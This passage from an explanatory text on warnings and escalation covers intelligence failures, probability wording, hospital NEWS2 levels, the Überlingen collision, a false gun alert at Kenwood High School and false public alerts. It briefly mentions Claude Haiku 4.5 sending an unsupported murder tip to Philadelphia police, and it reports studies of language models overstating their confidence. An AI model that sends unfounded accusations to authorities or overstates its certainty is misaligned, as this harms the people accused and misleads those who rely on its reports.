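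Wohlstetter's account fits the radar sighting well, since American bombers were due that morning, but it fits other parts of the story less well. The Navy didn't tell Army intelligence in Hawaii about its war warning, or that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. Both services had orders to share such information with as few people as possible, to protect their sources. Army analysts never received these signals, so they couldn't have overlooked them in the noise.

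The two commanders in Hawaii knew of the war warning, but according to Copple they waited for something clearer. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies decision theory to Pearl Harbor, treats this as a choice every analyst faces between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. Waiting makes a warning more accurate but leaves less time to act on it. Copple concludes that military plans shouldn't depend on unambiguous warning, because it may never arrive.

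### Why more sensitive warning may not help

Commanders who wait for clear evidence may miss an attack. Warning them sooner, on weaker evidence, could help, but the political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no such reform can prevent all failures. More sensitive warning produces more false alarms, and after enough of them leaders stop believing the next warning. Betts also argued that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so better analysis alone wouldn't be enough.

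An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a country faces 100 crises, two of which lead to an attack. A strict warning system catches half of the attacks and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other crises. A sensitive one catches 90% and gives a false alarm in 20%. Suppose also that leaders, like most of the students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, match how often they respond to how often the warnings are true.

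| | Strict system | Sensitive system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that draw a warning | 50% | 90% |
| Warnings that are true | 34% | 8% |
| Attacks that draw both a warning and a response | 17% | 8% |

The sensitive system detects more attacks but protects the country less. But if leaders responded to every warning, it would protect the country from 90% of attacks, while the strict system would protect it from only 50%. Betts's argument therefore depends on how quickly false alarms reduce leaders' trust, and evidence from hospitals and tornado warnings suggests this varies widely.

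"Inevitable" also means only that some failures will happen, so a government can still reduce their number. Copple describes one success, in which American and British intelligence correctly warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead. France and Germany were still caught off guard because they didn't believe Vladimir Putin was serious.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, and more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Israel relied on reservists, and its plans assumed that intelligence would give 48 hours' notice of an attack so that the reservists could reach the front.

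Earlier alarms had made that notice harder to believe. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, called 1971 "the Year of Decision" and then didn't attack. He made more threats in 1972. By 1973, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli analysts saw him as "a case of crying wolf". Egypt had also held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, which Copple says were meant to get Israel used to seeing troops there.

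In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Israel's defense minister and the army's chief of staff ordered costly preparations, including a partial mobilization. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said there would be no war. Egypt did not attack, and Zeira's reputation rose.

Many Israelis later concluded that the mobilization had deterred an attack. If so, the spring warning was true, and it looked false only because Israel had acted on it. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* uses documents from the time to dispute this, and Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, also says that Sadat did not intend to start the war then. Either way, the man who had dismissed the warning gained authority, much as Betts would predict.

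Zeira was confident because of a theory that Israelis called "the Concept". According to this theory, Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to prevent Israeli strikes deep inside Egypt. Good sources supported the theory, but in 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he already had. Zeira's staff watched Egypt's airfields for signs of a bombing campaign that Egypt no longer planned.

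Egypt added noise on purpose by announcing, about a week before the war, that it was calling up reservists for its yearly exercise, and then announcing the release of 20,000 of them. Troops near the canal were weak evidence of an attack anyway, because an exercise would put them there too.

Other evidence was much harder to explain away. On the night of October 4, Israel intercepted messages showing that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. If Israel's leaders had put the chance of war at 5%, and such an evacuation was 20 times as likely before a war as during an exercise, they should have raised the chance to about 51%. Zeira later testified that the news troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it, but he kept to the Concept.

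Israel also had secret listening devices in Egypt, which its leaders regarded as insurance against a surprise attack. Scholars and former officers say Zeira refused to turn them on until a few days before the war, and then only for a few hours, though he denied this. The leaders took the lack of reports from the devices as a sign that no attack was near.

On October 5, Israeli military intelligence sent the country's leaders a long list of signs that Egypt and Syria were ready to attack. Five of its six senior analysts on the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders didn't know that. Israel began a partial call-up only the next morning, hours before the attack.

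This history fits Betts's explanation better than Wohlstetter's. The signals reached senior officials, who dismissed them because of a fixed belief. But it doesn't show the failure was inevitable. Israel could have turned on the devices earlier, and intelligence officers could have told the leaders that most of the senior analysts disagreed with the official estimate.

### Whether a devil's advocate helps

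After the 1973 war, an official inquiry called for more dissent in Israeli intelligence, and the military set up a small department, known as the Devil's Advocate, to argue against prevailing assessments. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, report that by 2023 the department consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Most senior officials then believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted quiet. Before Hamas attacked on October 7, the head of the department challenged this view in writing on September 21 and 26, in a speech on September 26, and in a presentation to the head of military intelligence on September 27. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* says that the written warnings went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and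 the government.

The department reached the right answer, but this had no effect. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of resources would have persuaded the leaders. Officers had also dismissed warnings from people who had no official duty to disagree. A sergeant in signals intelligence wrote that Hamas was practicing a detailed plan of attack, and a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." A commander threatened to court-martial a soldier who watched the border if she kept reporting "nonsense".

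One failure can't show whether the department helped on other occasions. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 book on the department's first five decades. According to the book, the department worked better when the head of military intelligence trusted the person in charge of it. Its job is to unsettle other analysts, but the book also describes how the resulting friction can cut it off from the discussions it needs to follow. The book's standard for success is whether the department makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, which is easier to achieve than correct predictions but harder to measure.

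Betts listed devil's advocacy among reforms that are either impractical or "mixed blessings". One problem is that a devil's advocate would object even if the official view were right, so the objection is weak evidence. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, a 2001 laboratory study by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, found that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in a group than people playing the role. The Cipher Brief argues for training all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on a few official contrarians. That seems sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough in 2023, when ordinary analysts did question the assumptions and their superiors overruled them.

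An organization that wants a devil's advocate for AI warnings should therefore let that person do more than send memos, such as order one further check. It should also record which of the advocate's objections proved right, so that people have a reason to believe future ones.

### What "serious possibility" meant

Leaders can also misjudge a warning because they misread how likely its author thinks the danger is. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had thought it meant much lower odds.

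Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had argued over the text and signed it without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely.

Readers at the two ends of this gap would act differently. By the earlier rule, if a miss does twice as much harm as a false alarm, a warning is worth acting on when it has more than a one-in-three chance of being true. A reader who took "serious possibility" to mean 20% would do nothing, and one who took it to mean 80% would act.

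Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to odds, so that "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. They also wanted writers to use "possible" only when they couldn't estimate the odds at all, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious" or "distinct". Colleagues Kent called "poets" objected that he was giving language a false precision. Kent gave up on an official vocabulary. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* supported part of Kent's case, finding general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

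### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies now have an official vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
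| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These bands differ from Kent's. A chance of 85% is "probable" on his chart and "highly probable" in the directive, so a reader needs to know which scale the writer used.

The scale is also badly suited to rare dangers. In the earlier example of violent threats, a flagged chat had a 0.9% chance of containing a real threat, which is below the lowest band. After a reviewer confirmed it, the chance was 29%, which is "unlikely" on the scale but easily high enough to justify acting. Kent wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a reader who sees "improbable" will probably take it too lightly. For most warnings in this field, a number is safer than a word.

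The directive separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens, and confidence is how well the analyst thinks the quality and quantity of the evidence support that estimate. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Suppose two warnings each have a 30% chance of being true, but one follows a week of investigation and the other rests on a single blurry image. If someone must act at once, both deserve the same response. If there is time to check, checking the second is more useful, because one clear image could move the estimate to 2% or 95%. Stating how firm an estimate is, along with the estimate itself, therefore helps a manager decide where to send reviewers.

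In practice, separating likelihood from confidence hasn't worked well. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which the government released in 2024, found that agencies defined confidence differently and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". It also pointed out that likelihood and confidence can't be fully independent. It makes little sense to call an invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment, since weak evidence can't justify near certainty. A writer can avoid much of the confusion by replacing the confidence label with a reason, such as "this rests on one log file that nobody has compared with the original".

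### Grading the source apart from the claim

Military and intelligence services often attach a two-part code to a report. The letter grades the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for sources nobody can judge. The number grades the information. In Kent's list, a 1 means that other independent or reliable sources have confirmed the report, a 2 that it is probably true, and a 5 that it is probably false, with 3 and 4 for reports in between. A 6 means that nobody can judge whether it is true.

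The two grades are separate because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. A report graded A-5 comes from someone who is usually right but probably isn't this time. The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would have been an F-6, because the police didn't know who sent it or whether anything supported it.

For an AI system, the letter should come from its record on the same kind of warning, because a model that finds real software flaws may be poor at recognizing fraud. The number should depend on evidence about the particular case, and a reviewer shouldn't give a 1 just because a second model that read the same text agrees.

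### Whether numbers work better than words

The directive's critics think its bands are too fine. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief asks whether anyone can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points, and says very few of the thousands of assessments they worked on used the framework.

The best evidence favors stating likelihoods in numbers rather than words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of political events from a forecasting tournament to the levels that common verbal scales allow. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even with scales recommended for intelligence analysts, so putting the forecasts into words would have lost useful information.

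Stating likelihood in numbers can have both good and bad effects. For *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information than those who read verbal ones. In the road-salting experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, people made better decisions when they saw the chance of freezing. But when the national security professionals made estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task.

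These studies support giving decision-makers numerical probabilities, as long as someone checks them against what later happens. Adding the verbal term takes little effort and may help readers who are uncomfortable with percentages.

### How far to trust an AI's percentage

A language model will readily give a percentage for how likely its warning is to be true. The percentage is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely turn out to be true.

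*Large Language Models Are Overconfident and Amplify Human Bias*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, reports 2025 tests in which five models answered reasoning problems and said how sure they were of each answer. All five overestimated their chance of being right, by between 20% and 60%. People who did the same problems were about as accurate as the more advanced models but much less overconfident. Relative to people's, the models' overconfidence grew sharply on answers they were less sure of, which is where a reviewer most needs an accurate percentage.

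Forecasts are a closer match to warnings, because nobody knows the answer yet. KalshiBench, which Nel published in December 2025, tested five leading models on 300 prediction-market questions about events after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, and almost 40 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, whose accuracy was similar. More reasoning evidently didn't guarantee better calibration. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact figures are out of date.

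The 2026 evidence from software flaws concerns severity ratings rather than percentages, but it shows that a newer model overstates how serious flaws are. As described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview was much more reliable at judging whether a flaw existed than at judging how severe it was.

A model that is well calibrated in testing can be badly overconfident when an organization uses it where danger is rarer. Suppose half the cases in a developer's tests are dangerous, and 90% of the cases the model rates as 90% likely to be dangerous really are. Since the odds of danger started out even, the evidence behind those ratings must have raised them ninefold. If only 1% of cases in daily use are dangerous, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. The model may still report 90%, because it hasn't been given the lower rate.

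An organization can correct the model's stated probability by replacing it with the share of similar past warnings that proved true. If reviewers have checked 200 warnings the model marked "90%" and found 30 of them true, the organization should tell the decision-maker that the next such warning has a 15% chance of being true. It has to repeat the check whenever the model or the mix of cases changes. For very rare dangers, it may never have enough true cases to support a single figure, and then it should give a range.

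### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose a company's security agent sends this message: "Serious possibility that an employee is stealing customer data. Immediate attention recommended." A manager can't tell whether to call the police or finish lunch. The directive asks analysts to describe their sources, assess other explanations and name observations that would change their judgment. A version of the warning along those lines, with invented figures, might read:

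| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | An employee copied 40,000 customer records to an unfamiliar storage account at 2:10 a.m. and may be stealing them |
| Probability of theft | 15% (very unlikely), based on the outcomes of 200 similar warnings |
| Confidence | Low, because nobody has identified the owner of the storage account |
| Sources | The server's transfer log, which the agent can't edit (B-2 for the transfer itself). The agent has no evidence about the employee's motive |
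| Other explanations | An approved move to new storage, 60%. A misconfigured backup, 20%. Something else, 5% |
| Next observation | Ask the storage provider or the IT department who owns the account. If the company does, the chance of theft falls below 1%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to about 75% |

The last row is the most useful to the manager. The assumed probability that a company account was used is 2% for theft, 98% for an approved move, 95% for a backup and 50% for anything else. One phone call about the account can therefore nearly settle the question. Asking whether the employee often works late would be just as easy, but it would hardly change the estimate, because people who work late also run backups and move files.

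The table also separates two claims that the original message combined. The log makes it probable that the transfer happened, but gives almost no evidence of why. If the agent had given one probability for the whole story, the strong evidence for the transfer could have made the accusation seem better supported than it was.

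## Response levels, authority to act and calling off a false alarm

A manager who reads the rewritten warning about stolen customer data knows to ask who owns the storage account. She may not know how long to wait for an answer, whom to try next, or whether she is allowed to block the employee's access in the meantime. Organizations write escalation protocols to settle these questions before an incident.

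Organizations sort warnings into response levels and make one person responsible for each level. That person has a deadline to acknowledge the warning, and the acknowledgement must be a reply confirming that someone has seen the warning and is dealing with it. A delivery receipt doesn't count, because a phone can receive a message while its owner sleeps. Organizations also decide who takes over if no acknowledgement comes and who may cancel the alarm.

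### Response levels in British hospitals

British hospitals use a detailed protocol of this kind, based on the second version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2). Staff measure a patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Each measurement adds 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more points. A nurse can add up the score on paper without AI, but a hospital could attach the same kind of response levels to an AI's sepsis score.

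The score bands, monitoring intervals and responders below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017). The deadlines come from the college's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) and apply when the score is new for that patient.

| Score | Minimum monitoring | Who responds | Deadline for assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Nobody beyond routine care | None |
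| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate | None |
| 3 for any one measurement | Every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, who review the case and decide whether to escalate | None |
| 5–6 | Every hour | The nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment by a clinician skilled in acute illness | 60 minutes |
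| 7 or more | Continuous | The nurse immediately informs a doctor of at least specialist registrar level, and a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment | 30 minutes, then a senior review within 60 if the patient hasn't improved |

A patient with a breathing rate of 22 (2 points), a pulse of 95 (1 point) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1 point) scores 4 if everything else is normal, so a nurse looks at her and decides whether to do more. If her pulse rises to 115, she scores 5, and a clinician must assess her within an hour.

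The first version of the protocol treated a single extreme measurement as seriously as a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) changed this after an analysis of patient records found that escalating on one extreme measurement would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more bad outcomes. If both figures are relative increases, each extra escalation would detect, on average, about a thirteenth as many bad outcomes as the others. The college kept the trigger but gave it a milder response from the ward's own doctors.

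Patients with higher scores are more likely to die. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those whose first score was 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6, 13.3% at 7 or 8, and 27.6% at 9 or more. The difference between the second and third groups is small, even though the emergency team is called at 7. There is less evidence that the responses save lives. The college points out that when hospitals respond to the same score in different ways, researchers can't tell whether a poor result is due to the score or the response.

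Staff can override a low score more easily than a high one. A nurse who is worried about a patient may always escalate, however low the score. If she thinks the score is too high, she has to raise it with someone more senior, and the college recommends recording the reasons for not acting. A hospital that keeps these records, along with the times of each escalation and response, can later check who dismissed a true warning and why.

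Even this protocol leaves some points unclear. The 2017 chart calls for continuous monitoring at a score of 7 or more, and the 2020 guidance repeats that rule but also sets checks at every 30 minutes at first. The college wants every hospital to have a process that guarantees a response, but leaves each hospital to decide who comes if the first doctor doesn't.

Unanswered calls can use up all the time a warning provides. At one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, half of the true sepsis alerts gave less than 1.9 hours' notice. If the first two people called each let a one-hour deadline pass, the third would hear about those patients too late.

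England has added a second route for when the normal one fails. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can call a helpline if they think a patient is getting worse. NHS England (2026) counted 12,301 calls in the first 18 months. About a third of them (4,047) helped identify acute deterioration, a higher precision than the sepsis software had at any of those four health systems. These calls led to changes in treatment for 2,310 patients, including 524 transfers to a higher level of care. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that 72% of calls came through the route for families and carers. The figures can't show how many of these patients the regular team would have caught anyway.

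### Eleven unanswered calls and two opposite orders

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of a center in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes how one controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had shut off the center's main phone lines and the visual warning of conflicts between planes.

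Each plane also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision is close, orders the crew to climb or descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | Software at a neighboring center in Karlsruhe warns its controllers of the conflict |
| 116 to 47 | The Karlsruhe controllers phone Zurich 11 times without getting an answer |
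| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both planes |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Russian crew to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS orders the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Russian crew acknowledges it |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |

A rule that requires someone's agreement needs an exception for when that person doesn't answer. The Karlsruhe controllers knew of the danger 85 seconds before anyone in Zurich acted on it. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules let them act outside their own airspace only after coordinating with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach. A broadcast might have achieved nothing, because the investigators couldn't establish whether either crew was listening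 on that frequency.

The Russian crew noticed that their two orders conflicted. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS had ordered a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The airline's manual did not resolve the conflict, because it gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions but also banned maneuvers that went against a TCAS order.

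Either order on its own would probably have kept the planes apart. They collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed about that far above the descending Russian jet. If the Russian jet had stayed level or climbed, the Boeing would have passed at least that far below it.

Three months later the investigators recommended that pilots follow a TCAS order regardless of what a controller tells them before, during or after it, unless complying is too dangerous. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the UN's aviation standards body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, amended its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS precedence. Japan had asked for the same change after a near-collision in 2001.

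TCAS is the better choice in the last seconds because the units in the two planes coordinate, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The Zurich controller couldn't see those orders, and he had turned back to a third plane. The crews couldn't have checked for themselves either, since the planes were closing at more than 360 meters a second in the dark. At that altitude, TCAS is designed to give its first advisory 48 seconds before the closest approach and its order at 35 seconds. The crew can use those 13 seconds to look around and get ready, but after that they have to follow the order.

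Whether a machine's warning should outrank a person's judgment depends partly on the harm a false alarm could do. An unnecessary TCAS order usually does little harm, since the pilots only have to climb or descend briefly. A license-plate alert can lead to an armed stop, so the dispatcher's check should outrank the camera. In both cases, someone has to decide beforehand which source prevails and when normal authority returns. The investigators addressed both points for TCAS by recommending that pilots follow it until it indicated that the conflict was over.

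### Provisional steps while a check is under way

When harm could occur before a check is finished, an organization can often take a milder step first and reverse it if the alarm proves false. The manager in the data-theft example could block transfers to the unfamiliar storage account while she finds out who owns it. If it belongs to the company, she lifts the block, and the work has been delayed by an hour. Calling the police about the employee would be much harder to undo.

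Under NEWS2, if nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is new, staff must assume it is until someone confirms otherwise. New confusion adds 3 points, so the patient who scored 4 now scores 7 and gets an emergency assessment. If a relative says she is always like this and the clinician agrees, her score goes back to 4.

The earlier formulas can show when a provisional step is worth taking. As before, p is the chance that the danger is real, h the chance that it strikes during the check, s the share of real dangers that the check confirms, and M the cost of a miss. Let g be the cost of the provisional step when the alarm is false, and e the chance that it holds off a danger that would otherwise strike during the check. If the danger is real, the step saves h × e × s × M on average, because the check still has to confirm the danger afterward. The step is worthwhile when:

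p > g/(g + h × e × s × M)

Suppose a warning has a 5% chance of being true and a real danger has a 20% chance of striking during the check. With the earlier costs of 1,000 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, and a step that costs 1 and works 80% of the time, the average costs are:

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Check, and do nothing until the result | 15.0 |
| Act fully at once | 9.5 |
| Take the provisional step, then check | 8.7 |

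The threshold for taking the provisional step here is only about 0.7%. But the step has only a small advantage over acting at once, and that advantage disappears if the loss from the step is 2 instead of 1, so a provisional step has to be mild.

People forget to lift temporary measures, so a block on an account, for example, should expire after a set time unless a named person renews it. Some measures do harm that lasts after they end. Taki Allen, a teenager at Kenwood High School, needed therapy after police handcuffed him by mistake.

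### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, Allen, who was 16, was eating Doritos outside his school near Baltimore with three friends after football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches the district's camera feeds for guns, flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
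| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Trained people looked at the images and correctly identified a false alarm within two minutes, but police still came 17 minutes after the cancellation. According to the students' account, summarized by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. One officer later thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

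Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. Under the district's procedure, its safety office decides whether to call the police, and other school staff get alerts only to stay informed. But nothing stopped one of those other staff from starting a police response. Extra recipients also make it more likely that someone will miss a cancellation. If each recipient independently had a 95% chance of noticing it in time, the chance that at least one would miss it would be 54% with 15 recipients and 14% with three.

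The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone screen could make a user overlook the cancellation text. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds. According to the students' complaint, she had sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage, which would not have updated to show a later cancellation.

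The police department had the information it needed to prevent the stop. Its facilitator had helped cancel the alert, and ten of its people were on the notification list. The precinct also had six minutes between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. A dispatcher could have sent the cars provisionally and used those minutes to ask the safety office whether it had validated the alert.

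A principal should be allowed to challenge a cancellation, as long as she tells the police that the safety office cleared the alert and explains why she disagrees. A stricter rule that forbade principals to call the police about an alert would go too far, since the safety office could one day cancel a true alert. The helpline calls in English hospitals also show that people outside the usual chain are often right.

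School staff told the investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general couldn't verify this because nobody produced attendance records. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

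The inspector general also found that the software had shown no bias, since it looks at objects and takes no account of race. Software that ignores race can still make more errors with some groups than others. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have alerted the police if the boys had been white. That question is about the principal's decision, which the finding about the software doesn't address.

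The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. Of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required the police. The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% in Allen's case. Even if alerts with that rating are more reliable than most, staff had good reason to doubt the number given this record.

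Some of the alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so these figures don't mean that 99% were mistakes. There were several thousand alerts, so the fewer than 1% that did need the police could still number in the dozens. The county says in its statement that Omnilert helped to "prevent bad outcomes" in some cases, but it describes none of them, so it is hard to judge how many real guns the system has found. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. An injured student alleges that the system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting began. No court has yet established this.

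On November 17, 2026, the four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. They want damages and an order barring the district and police from using the system until they have adequate verification procedures and training. On the evidence so far, the verification was adequate that evening, and a better way of cancelling alerts would have protected the students more.

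### Two false alerts to the public

Calling off an alarm is harder when the whole public has received it. On the morning of January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones and television stations across the state. It warned that a ballistic missile was on its way and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* explains that one person could send the alert because the agency didn't require a second officer to confirm it. A second officer who understood that it was a drill could have stopped the alert.

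Two minutes later, at 8:09, the agency told the governor that the alert was false. According to MPR News (2018), it posted a notice on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20. The governor shared the notice at 8:24 and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password. The agency didn't send a correction through the alert system until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

For most of that time, people who had received the warning on their phones had to look elsewhere to learn that it was false. Many tried to call the emergency number, but congested lines kept many calls from connecting. Nicole McGinnis of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, told a Senate committee that the delay had worsened the panic. The FCC's final report, as quoted in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, concludes that reasonable safeguards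 and protocols would have prevented both the alert and the delay.

Software caused the false alert in Nevada on December 4, 2025. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that hadn't happened. USGS (2026) traced the error to false readings from five seismometers. Communications faults between Reno and the data centers had corrupted three of the readings, a fourth instrument had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up local noise. Because three of the readings weren't independent, the agreement among the five stations was weaker evidence than it looked.

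Nobody could have reviewed the alert first, because an earthquake warning is useful only if it arrives within seconds. The software had safeguards against false readings like these, but they weren't good enough. USGS announced the cancellation on X in a message that gave the time of the alerts, 8:06 a.m., and said there had been no earthquake (2 News Nevada, 2025).

A slow cancellation probably did more harm in Hawaii than it would have in Nevada. Someone who takes cover from an earthquake can tell within a minute or two that the ground isn't shaking. A family sheltering from a missile has no such sign, and will stay frightened until somebody they trust tells them it's over. An organization therefore has to call off a false alarm faster when it is harder for people to see for themselves that the alarm was false.

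### How to call off an alarm

A cancellation should go out through the same channel as the alarm. Hawaii's notice on social media was accurate, but people had no particular reason to be watching that channel. TCAS handles this well, because the crew in each plane hears "clear of conflict" over the same loudspeaker that carried the order to climb or descend.

People can still miss a cancellation sent through the same channel as the alert. At Kenwood, it reached the principal's phone, but she overlooked it because she was still looking at the alert. The update should change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the original link sees "cancelled" across the picture. Staff should forward this link and never a screenshot.

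The cancellation also has to reach everyone who received the alarm, including people who heard about it from somebody else. The system can keep a list of the people it alerted directly, but anyone who passes an alert on should have to record whom they told. If the Kenwood principal had recorded in the alert system that she had called the school's officer, the safety office could have seen at 7:17 that a cancelled alert was on its way to the police.

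One person should be responsible for the cancellation until every recipient who could act on the alarm has acknowledged it. Kenwood's safety office considered its job finished once it had cancelled the alert in the system. Someone with that responsibility would have noticed that the principal hadn't replied and phoned her in the 11 minutes available. The person responsible also needs the authority and the means to send the message alone, at any hour, so that a governor who can't log in to his account doesn't delay it.

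Deciding that an alarm is false needs more care than sending the cancellation message, because if the decision is wrong, staff will stop responding to a true warning. The decision should meet the same standard of evidence as any other decision to dismiss a warning, and the owner should record the reason. If new evidence appears later, staff should raise a new alert instead of reviving the old one, so that nobody confuses the two.

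Organizations should write the cancellation message in advance, leaving blanks for the details. For Kenwood it might have read: "CANCELLED at 7:06 p.m. The 7:04 gun alert at Kenwood High School was false. No gun seen. Do not send police. Reply OK to confirm." Like the USGS message, it identifies the alarm and states that the reported danger isn't there. It also tells people not to send police, which matters because some of them may be about to call.

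Organizations need to practice cancelling alarms as well as sending them. One useful measure in a drill is how long the last recipient takes to acknowledge the cancellation. The average would have looked fine at Kenwood, even though one person missed the cancellation. Drills can also cause false alarms. Hawaii's false alert began as an exercise and NORAD's in 1979 began as a computer test, so staff should mark every drill message as a drill and use a system that can't reach the public.

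## Referring a warning to the police or another outside authority

Once an organization refers a warning to the police, it no longer controls what happens next. A school safety office can cancel its own alert, but it can't order officers to leave a house or a prosecutor to drop a charge, which is a good reason to refer cautiously. But a company also can't undo the consequences of keeping a true warning to itself, as happened with OpenAI in 2026.

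### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.
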